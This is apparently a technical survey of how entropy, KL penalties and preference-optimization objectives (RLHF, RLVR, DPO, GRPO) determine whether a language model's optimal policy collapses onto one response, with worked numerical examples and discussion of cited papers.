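# Low-Entropy Assumptions About Optimal Language Policies and Their Effects on Alignment Objectives

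## Language models as policies, and what entropy measures

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. Later stages, called post-training, adjust the model so that it follows instructions, writes answers people like, or solves problems that a program can check. Many of these stages optimize an objective, a formula that turns the model's outputs into a score. The *optimal policy* of an objective is the probability distribution over responses that scores highest, whether or not training reaches it.

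A *low-entropy assumption* is the premise that the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one response, or on very few tokens at each step. A derivation can depend on this premise without stating it. The harm this does depends on the request. It is smaller for the sum of the primes below 20, which has one correct value, than for a short poem about a goldfish, which can be written well in many ways.

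### One choice or many

A *prompt* is the text that goes into the model, and a *response* (or completion) is the text that comes out. Both consist of *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To produce each token of the response, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A sampling program then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the program draws a special token that ends the response.

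Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a general word for such a rule. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a *policy* as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. One of his examples is a thermostat that turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F and off otherwise. That policy is deterministic, since in every state one action has probability 1. A language model's policy is its distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, and it is usually spread out: two samples from the same prompt tend to differ. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on making reinforcement learning for language models more stable, writes the probability of a response as the product of its token probabilities:

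$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A three-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36.

The product allows two framings of what the model is doing. In the *bandit* framing, the whole response is one action. The policy receives a prompt, picks one response from a very large set, and gets a single reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that feedback is sparse in this framing because one number has to cover an entire response. In the *token-level* framing, every token is an action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as all the text so far, the actions as the tokens in the vocabulary, and the transition as adding the chosen token to the end of the text.

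In practice, training methods mix the two views. Rafailov and colleagues observe that the classic method of learning from human feedback fits its reward to complete responses and then optimizes token by token. Other algorithms stay closer to the bandit view, even though their updates act on tokens. In Lambert's example, two responses score 3 and 1. Their average is 2, so every token in the better response receives a credit of +1 and every token in the worse one receives −1, whatever each token contributed.

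Both framings describe the same distribution, but a low-entropy assumption means that one response holds nearly all the probability in the bandit framing, and only that few tokens are plausible at each step in the token-level framing. The token-level assumption is a much weaker claim about whole responses, since two equally likely tokens at each of 100 steps give $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) equally likely responses. Establishing the token-level assumption therefore doesn't establish the bandit one.

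### Entropy of a token and of a response

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is. The measure goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. If the policy gives each of them 25%, the entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four answers. If one answer has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. A deterministic policy has entropy zero. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives a rough count of the answers with substantial probability, which is 4 for the uniform policy and about 1.2 for the concentrated one.

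*Token entropy* applies this formula to the next token. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), a paper on maintaining exploration during training, stresses that token entropy is a property of the whole vocabulary distribution at a step, not of the sampled token. An improbable token can be sampled from a low-entropy distribution. The paper's definition also includes the *temperature*, a setting that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution, so entropy figures at different temperatures are not comparable.

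*Sequence entropy* is the uncertainty about the whole response. It equals the expected sum of the token entropies along the way, so it can be large even when most steps look close to settled. For example, 200-token responses with an average token entropy of 0.05 nats have a sequence entropy of 10 nats, which corresponds to about 22,000 equally likely responses. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) point out in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that a model trained with a reward for sequence entropy can collect it just by writing longer responses, so they divided the entropy term by the response's length.

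Papers on entropy loss during training usually report neither of these quantities exactly. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines "policy entropy" as token entropy averaged over the positions of a response, then over responses and prompts. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* uses the same kind of average and notes that it is also called "sequence-level mean entropy", which is easy to mistake for sequence entropy. The average can be small even when a response includes an important choice. If 99 of a response's 100 tokens are forced and the other selects uniformly among four equally good answers, the average is 0.014 nats, while the sequence entropy is 1.39 nats.

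Sequence entropy also has a limitation, because it counts differences in wording along with differences in substance. If each of the four answers has ten equally likely phrasings, the sequence entropy is $\ln 40$, or 3.69 nats, of which 1.39 comes from the choice of answer and 2.30 from the choice of phrasing. A policy that always gave the same answer, but in ten equally likely phrasings, would still have a sequence entropy of 2.30 nats.

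### KL divergence in its two directions

Entropy describes one distribution. Training objectives also need a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because it averages over the first distribution. In Lambert's convention, $P$ is the target and $Q$ is the model in training. *Forward* KL is then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$, an average over the target's responses, and *reverse* KL is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$, an average over the model's own.

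The four-answer example shows how much the order of the distributions in the KL divergence matters. Suppose the target is uniform and the model puts 97% on one answer and 1% on each of the others. The forward divergence is 2.08 nats and the reverse is 1.22. If the model drops the three minor answers, the reverse divergence rises only to 1.39, but the forward divergence becomes infinite because the target assigns probability to answers to which the model assigns none. An objective built on reverse KL therefore puts only a finite penalty on abandoning valid answers.

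KL divergence adds up over tokens much as entropy does. According to *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), the expected sum of the token divergences equals the divergence over whole responses if both calculations use the same distribution over finished responses and matching token probabilities. The paper also splits the divergence into a part for what a response decides and a part for how it is worded. When the reward and what happens after the response depend only on the decision, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps the original distribution of wordings for each decision.

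### Three training settings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the oldest of the three settings that matter here. Çağatan and Akgün describe its standard form. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. They then sample pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which of the two is better, and fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a score, so that the preferred responses tend to score higher. (The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired comparisons.) Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize

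$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the policy's own responses. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and the penalty grows as the trained policy departs from it. This penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment, and a policy optimized too far against it ends up exploiting its errors. The weight $\beta$ is the *regularization strength*. Lambert explains that a larger value keeps the model closer to its starting point, while a smaller one leaves it freer to increase reward. Because the trained policy comes first in the divergence, the penalty for dropping responses is finite. For example, with a uniform reference over four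 answers, a policy that keeps only one of them incurs a penalty of $1.39\beta$. Some objectives replace the penalty with an *entropy bonus*, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference over a fixed set of responses. Reinforcement learning with either term is commonly called *soft RL*.

Training directly on comparisons uses the same human judgments but is simpler. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on post-training describes how DPO combines the reward model and the reinforcement learning into one loss on pairs of responses. For each pair, the loss compares how far the policy has raised or lowered the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, with how far it has done so for the rejected one. The loss still includes the coefficient $\beta$. The model learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates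 no responses during training. Older-style RLHF keeps sampling new responses from the current policy, so its training data changes as the policy changes.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. It returns 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, though some versions give partial credit. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, and a few lines of code extract its final number and compare it with 77. In another, the model is asked for a Fibonacci function, and unit tests run the submitted program on known cases. Training samples several responses to each problem, makes the correct ones more likely, and returns to the same problems, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty from this stage, because a checking program is harder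 to exploit than a learned reward model and because the penalty limits exploration.

A verifiable problem can have more than one correct answer. Lambert reports that the group that coined the term "verifiable" first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards. "Verifiable" covers more, since a unit test can accept many different correct programs. Even the arithmetic problem, where the final number is unique, allows many responses, because the response includes the working and a great many different workings end in 77.

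### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of entropy in training often conflate three claims: that an objective has a deterministic optimum, that a derivation assumes one, and that a deterministic model is desirable. Any of these can be true without the others, and each requires a different kind of evidence, so the following sections examine them in turn.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out mathematically when an objective has a deterministic optimum. If the objective is average reward alone and one response scores higher than all others, the only optimal policy puts probability 1 on that response. If several responses tie for the highest reward, there are infinitely many optimal policies, including deterministic ones and ones that spread probability across the tied responses. In the earlier example, if a checking program accepts all four answers,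 the uniform policy and the 97% policy both earn an average reward of exactly 1. Adding a KL penalty of any positive strength leaves a single optimal policy, the *target distribution*, which reweights the reference policy by reward and keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy could produce.

A derivation presupposes a deterministic optimum when one of its steps is valid only for a nearly deterministic policy. For example, it might start from an objective whose optimum is spread over many responses, then replace a sum over all responses with its largest term or treat all but a few tokens at each step as negligible. The resulting formula can be wrong for the original objective. A derivation can also reach a deterministic optimum without assuming one. If a single response has the highest reward, the policy that maximizes average reward always gives that response, and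 proving this requires no assumption about entropy. Distinguishing the two cases requires checking each step of the derivation.

Whether a deterministic model is desirable depends on the task and how people use the model, so algebra alone cannot answer the question. If someone asks once for the sum of the primes below 20, it does not matter whether the model always replies in the same words. But fifty identical programs are no more useful than one to someone who samples fifty solutions to a hard programming problem, hoping that one passes the tests.

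## Working out which policy an objective calls optimal

We can determine exactly whether an objective has a deterministic optimum, and for the common objectives the calculation is short. We ignore the neural network and treat the probability of each response as a free variable, requiring only that the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. We then write the objective as a function of these probabilities, find the values that maximize it, and compare good responses by taking the ratio of their optimal probabilities. Real networks cannot represent every distribution, and training can end at a narrower distribution than the optimum, but diagnosing either problem requires first knowing the optimum.

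Dymetman uses an example small enough to work out by hand. A prompt has five possible answers, A to E, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only A, B and C are valid, so the reference policy gives a valid answer half the time. Two sets of rewards lead to different behavior. *Equal* rewards give 1 to each valid answer and 0 to the others, as a checking program would. *Graded* rewards give 1.0 to A, 0.9 to B and C, and 0 to D and E, as a learned reward model might if it scored A slightly higher.

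### Average reward alone

The average reward of a policy is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, which is linear in the probabilities. Under graded rewards, moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises the average by 0.001, however much probability A already has, so the optimal policy puts all the probability on A. The optimal policy would be the same if the rewards of A and B differed by only 0.0001.

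Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, apply this argument to models that learn from confidence scores instead of outside feedback. The reward for each token is the log-probability that a model fine-tuned on good writing gives it. The policy that maximizes this reward at every step always picks that model's most probable token. In the five-answer example, if the reference policy supplied the confidence scores, the optimal policies would choose only D and E, the two most probable answers and the only wrong ones.

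Under equal rewards, A, B and C tie, and the objective has the same value for every policy that gives only valid answers. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* that a small added reward for dissimilarity between two samples from the policy can break such a tie. If the reward's weight is positive but below a certain limit, every optimal policy is still fully correct and also covers every kind of correct solution. In the example, if two different answers have dissimilarity 1 and two identical ones have 0, any weight between 0 and 0.5 makes giving each valid answer a probability of one third the only optimum. Without such a term, which of the tied policies training reaches depends on the starting point, the update rule and chance.

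Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave a formal account of what they call *distribution collapse*. Their main point is that neither better exploration nor a better reward would cure it. If training sampled every possible text, the optimal policy would still produce only the highest-scoring one. The same holds if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, and they argue that even then nobody would want a model that writes a single text. (They concede that there is a case for the opposite view in tasks such as translation.)

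The argument for a low-entropy optimal policy is strongest when a single text has the highest score. When many texts tie for the highest score, the objective does not require the policy to choose only one of them. Whether ties occur depends largely on the source of the reward. Exact ties are rare with a learned reward model because its scores are real-valued, but a program that returns 0 or 1 produces a tie on every prompt that has more than one correct response.

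### Adding a reverse-KL penalty

Written out as sums over responses, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

To maximize it, introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

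Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the target distribution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dymetman proves that this is the only optimum by rewriting the objective as $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Every other policy scores below the optimum by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. Maximizing penalized reward is therefore equivalent to matching the distribution $\pi^*$.

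Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the target distribution as the posterior. They value this interpretation because it separates choosing a target from approximating it, and either step can go wrong. For example, a model may repeat itself because its target is narrow or because it approximates a broad target badly.

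The sum $Z$ runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it for a real model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, avoid it by comparing two responses at a time, since $Z$ cancels in the ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

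This is the most useful formula for judging an objective. It needs only two reference probabilities, two rewards and $\beta$, all of which are available before training.

Valid answers have equal rewards, so the exponential factor in the ratio between any two of them is 1, and A, B and C keep the proportions 0.20 : 0.44 : 0.36 at every $\beta$. The regularization strength changes only the total share of valid answers, which is 73% at $\beta = 1$, 88% at 0.5 and 99.995% at 0.1. Lowering $\beta$ further has almost no effect on this prompt.

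The strength that a given success rate requires depends on the reference policy. If the reference is valid with probability $v$ and the goal is validity $\mu$, Dymetman's formula is

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \ln\frac{1-v}{v}}$$

For 90% validity, this gives a $\beta$ of 0.46 when the reference model is right half the time and 0.23 when it is right one time in ten. Even for a reference model that succeeds once in a million attempts, $\beta$ only has to fall to about 0.06. Because the same $\beta$ implies such different success rates for different reference models, Dymetman recommends choosing the success rate first and calculating $\beta$ from it.

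With graded rewards, the target at $\beta = 0.1$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. This is more even than with equal rewards because A's extra reward offsets its low reference probability. At $\beta = 0.01$, A's probability is 0.9998. A overtakes B as $\beta$ falls below $0.1 / \ln(0.22/0.10)$, or about 0.127, the point where the reward gap balances the ratio of their reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of switch in a simulation with 100 possible tokens and two high-reward regions, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The formula predicted a switch at $\beta = 0.132$, and the optimized policy changed its preferred region between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

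The penalty for collapsing onto one answer explains why the target narrows so quickly. Under graded rewards, a policy that keeps the proportions 0.20 : 0.44 : 0.36 has an average reward of 0.92, while one that always answers A has an average of 1.0, so collapsing gains 0.08. Collapsing also raises the divergence from the reference by 1.61 nats, which adds a penalty of $1.61\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.16 and the mixed policy scores higher, but at $\beta = 0.01$ it is 0.016 and the deterministic policy scores higher.

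Real settings can be more extreme. GX-Chen and colleagues describe $\beta = 0.001$ as common. With that value, if two responses have the same reference probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response $e^{100}$, or roughly $10^{43}$, times as likely as the other. A learned reward model could easily produce a gap of that size between two answers that people would find equally good.

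### Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus

Because an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$ amounts to a uniform reference, the reference probabilities drop out of the formula:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Under equal rewards, the three valid answers now have the same probability at every $\beta$, and the reference policy no longer affects them. Differences in reward still matter. With graded rewards, A has a probability of 58% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.99% at $\beta = 0.01$. The policy is more concentrated on A than with the KL penalty, because A's low reference probability no longer reduces its share.

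A uniform reference works for five answers but causes problems for text, because nearly every string of tokens is nonsense. Suppose one string in $10^{30}$ is a valid response with reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. At $\beta = 0.02$, the optimal policy produces a valid response about five times in a billion. Raising that to 50% requires lowering $\beta$ to about 0.0145, where a reward gap of 0.1 between two good responses already makes one 1,000 times as probable as the other. An entropy bonus strong enough to keep good answers balanced would therefore make the optimal policy produce mostly nonsense.

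Some objectives use both terms. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ together with an entropy bonus of weight $\eta$ has the optimum

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)} \, e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

The bonus flattens the reference policy, and the two weights together reduce the effect of reward. If both weights are 0.05, the formula takes the square root of each reference probability. With equal rewards, the resulting probabilities of A, B and C are 0.26, 0.39 and 0.35.

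### Reversing the direction of the penalty

A forward-KL penalty, $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, is infinite for a policy that drops any of the reference policy's responses, so it might seem to guarantee a diverse optimum. The derivation shows how far that is true. Apart from constants, the objective is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + \beta \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) \ln \pi(y)$, and setting its derivative equal to a multiplier $\Lambda$ gives

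$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the one number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This form assumes that the reference policy can produce at least one of the highest-scoring responses.) GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this is a different family of distributions from the exponential one. Two responses with equal rewards still keep their reference ratio. With unequal rewards, the ratio grows roughly in proportion to $1/\beta$ instead of exponentially.

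The optimal policies for the five-answer example, in percent, are as follows.

| Rewards and strength | Regularizer | A | B | C | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, 0.1 | Reverse KL | 20.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 | below 0.01 |
| | Entropy bonus | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | below 0.01 |
| | Forward KL | 19.0 | 41.9 | 34.3 | 4.8 |
| Graded, 0.1 | Reverse KL | 40.5 | 32.7 | 26.8 | below 0.01 |
| | Entropy bonus | 57.6 | 21.2 | 21.2 | below 0.01 |
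| | Forward KL | 60.7 | 18.9 | 15.5 | 4.9 |
| Graded, 0.01 | Reverse KL | 99.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | Entropy bonus | 99.99 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | Forward KL | 95.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

At a strength of 0.01, the forward-KL optimum is still concentrated, but it leaves B and C with about 4% between them, far more than the other two regularizers do. The penalty also keeps probability on the invalid answers, because it penalizes lowering the probability of any answer the reference policy gives, regardless of quality. At 0.1 with graded rewards, the forward-KL optimum is more concentrated on A than the reverse-KL optimum and is also wrong more often.

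The usual description of forward KL as "mass covering" comes from the problem of minimizing forward KL to a fixed target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, maximizing reward with a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL to any fixed target, so the description does not carry over to the penalized objective.

This matters in practice because the penalty a paper names may not match the one in the code. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt and adds a KL penalty. Dymetman treats GRPO as optimizing the reverse-KL objective exactly. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) find that the penalty, as the algorithm's formula defines it, estimates reverse KL correctly when the current policy generated the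 samples, but that its gradient in that case is the gradient of KL from the reference policy to the trained one. (They label this direction "reverse", the opposite of Lambert's convention.) GRPO therefore settles at a policy other than the exponential reweighting. They show that the usual target is restored by using a penalty with the intended gradient and no longer dividing rewards by their standard deviation within the group.

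### The limit of a weak penalty

As $\beta$ falls toward zero with equal rewards, the target loses its invalid answers and the valid ones keep their proportions. The limit is the *filtered model*, which is the reference policy restricted to valid answers and rescaled to add up to 1. In the example it is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). Dymetman's theorem states the sense in which the target $\pi^*$ approaches the filtered model $p_*$. Each probability converges, the total variation distance goes to zero, and so does the forward divergence,

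$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_* \,\|\, \pi^*) = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1-v}{v}\, e^{-1/\beta}\right)$$

where $v$ is again the reference policy's chance of a valid answer. In the example this is 0.31 nats at $\beta = 1$ and 0.00005 at $\beta = 0.1$. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, p_*)$, is infinite at every positive $\beta$, since the target always leaves some probability on answers that the filtered model excludes. For the same reason, a language model cannot be trained toward the filtered model by minimizing reverse KL to it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, who had already established the first two kinds of convergence, do take the filtered model as an explicit training target, but they approach it with other divergences.

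The filtered model has a second property that explains why the limit selects it. For any policy $q$ that gives only valid answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_*) + \ln \frac{1}{v}$$

The last term is the same for every such policy, so the filtered model is the fully valid policy closest to the reference. In the example its divergence is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.75 for an even split among A, B and C and 2.30 for always answering A. Any positive $\beta$, however small, therefore gives the filtered model the highest score of the three. Many developers of reasoning models remove the penalty, which is different from making it very weak, because at $\beta = 0$ all three policies score the same.

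In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result for sequences of decisions. As the penalty vanishes in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy tends to the reward-maximizing policy closest to the reference. They also construct a policy that filters each decision separately, and the two limits can differ. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly between two opening tokens, and 90% of its continuations are valid after one but only 10% after the other. If later rewards are not discounted, filtering whole responses gives a policy that opens with the more reliable token 90% of the time. Filtering each token separately, by keeping every token from which a valid ending is still possible, leaves the opening choice at 50–50. Two derivations described as keeping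 the correct options can therefore have different optimal policies.

### Two accounts of the same target

Dymetman's theorem appears to show that a weak KL penalty preserves diversity, while the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper suggests the opposite. Both papers use the same target distribution but judge it by different standards. Dymetman asks what the target loses relative to the reference policy, and GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether every high-reward response has a high probability, which is their informal definition of a "multimodal" target.

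Under the original reference policy, the two standards largely agree, but they differ under a more lopsided one. If the reference policy gives the three valid answers probabilities of 0.49, 0.005 and 0.005, the filtered model gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, with an entropy of 0.11 nats. By Dymetman's standard this is the best possible result, since no fully valid policy is closer to the reference. By the other standard it is a failure, because two of the three correct answers have very little probability and no choice of $\beta$ will restore it.

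Graded rewards create no tension. Dymetman's appendix extends the theorem to any bounded reward that reaches its maximum, and the limit is the reference policy restricted to the responses with the highest score. In the example, only A has the highest score, so the limit is deterministic.

The abstract of the published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), states that weak regularization and equal verifiable rewards "tend to" concentrate the target on a single high-reward region. "Tend to" is an important qualification because equal rewards concentrate the target only if the reference policy was already lopsided among the correct answers, and 0.20 : 0.44 : 0.36 is a counterexample to any stronger claim.

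How often reference policies are that lopsided has to be measured, and the result depends on whether one counts individual texts or kinds of answer. Two texts can differ greatly in probability because of wording alone, so the relevant comparison is between the total reference probabilities of different kinds of answer. Equal rewards preserve the ratio of those totals too.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number, in most cases 1, which was more probable at the start. This is more collapse than their formula predicts. The target keeps the starting ratio, so any run that settled on 2 moved away from it. The result is good evidence that such training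 collapses, but it does not show that the objective is the cause. Their remedy, which raises the rewards of good but improbable responses, changes the target itself.

### Whether nonzero probabilities rule out collapse

Some papers infer from the target formula that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) state this as a formal corollary in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. In their method, a generator learns to write subtly wrong reasoning steps while a second model learns to detect them, and both objectives include a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. Because the exponential factor is always positive, the optimal policy gives every action some probability if the reference policy does. Juneja, Nathani and Wang conclude that the generator cannot "collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

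The proof is correct, but it establishes less than the name "avoidance of mode collapse" suggests. Under graded rewards at $\beta = 0.01$, all five answers have positive probability, as the corollary requires, but the entropy is only 0.002 nats. B would appear about once in 10,000 samples, and D about once in $10^{43}$. In practice, the policy has collapsed. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-scoring actions as the regularization strength goes to zero.

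A guarantee that depends on $\beta$ is more informative. Since $Z$ cannot exceed $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward, every response keeps at least a fraction $e^{-(r_{\max}-r(y))/\beta}$ of its reference probability. For a response that scores 1 below the best, this minimum is 37% at $\beta = 1$, 0.005% at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $10^{-44}$ at $\beta = 0.01$.

Korbak and colleagues' claim that the KL penalty avoids distribution collapse needs the same qualification. The claim holds when $\beta$ is large compared with the reward gaps between good answers. When $\beta$ is much smaller than those gaps, the regularized optimum is almost the same as the deterministic policy they set out to avoid.

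## Where preference optimization assumes one best answer

Direct methods of preference optimization usually begin with a regularized objective, whose optimal policy spreads probability over many responses, and convert it into a loss on pairs of responses. A low-entropy assumption can enter during this conversion, or through the labels, the choice of a coefficient, or changes developers later make to the loss. The derivations of DPO, IPO, SimPO and MMPO include an example of each.

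### DPO and the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model links rewards to choices. If two responses have rewards $r(y_1)$ and $r(y_2)$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 0.1 gives 52.5%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. No finite gap gives 100%.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, combine this model with the target distribution, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. They first take logarithms and solve for the reward:

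$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

They then substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The normalizer $Z$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference. Finally, they replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and maximize the likelihood of the recorded choices. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

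$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

None of these steps requires a concentrated optimum. The first rules out a deterministic policy, because it takes the logarithm of every response's probability. Rafailov and colleagues also list preserving diversity among the purposes of the KL term.

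In the five-answer example, the conversion preserves the target. Under graded rewards, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.9, so raters should choose A over B 52.5% of the time. Fitting DPO to that proportion at $\beta = 0.1$ makes A 1.24 times as likely as B, the same ratio as in the target distribution (40.5% to 32.7%).

More generally, if a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$, the fitted policy satisfies

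$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 55% of raters prefer the first of two answers and the reference policy gives both the same probability. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy reproduces the raters' split of 55 to 45. At $\beta = 0.1$ it favors the first answer by 7.4 to 1, and at $\beta = 0.01$ by about 500 million to 1. A developer who chooses a small $\beta$ therefore adds a low-entropy assumption that is not in the derivation.

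DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a restricted policy in which DPO lowers the expected reward below the base policy's, even with unlimited Bradley–Terry data. The failure disappears if comparisons between the first two responses far outnumber the other comparisons. This problem is separate from low entropy, but it can also make a trained model differ from the target.

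### A derivation of DPO from changes in probability

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives the same loss without starting from the KL-regularized objective. The paper describes the change from a reference policy to a target policy with a distribution proportional to $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which gives the most weight to the responses whose probability must grow by the largest factor. It proves that if the preference data encode this distribution, DPO's log-ratio is the only form of reward that recovers the target.

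The condition is hard to satisfy. It holds, for example, when the preferred responses come from the reference policy and the rejected ones come from a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi^*(y)\big)^{\beta}$. This second policy overproduces the responses that the target policy would produce less often.

Won and colleagues tested the theorem on small artificial distributions. In one test, the target was much flatter than the reference policy, and DPO converged to the target and got closer to it than the other losses they tried. This is direct evidence that DPO can learn a policy with more entropy than the one it started from.

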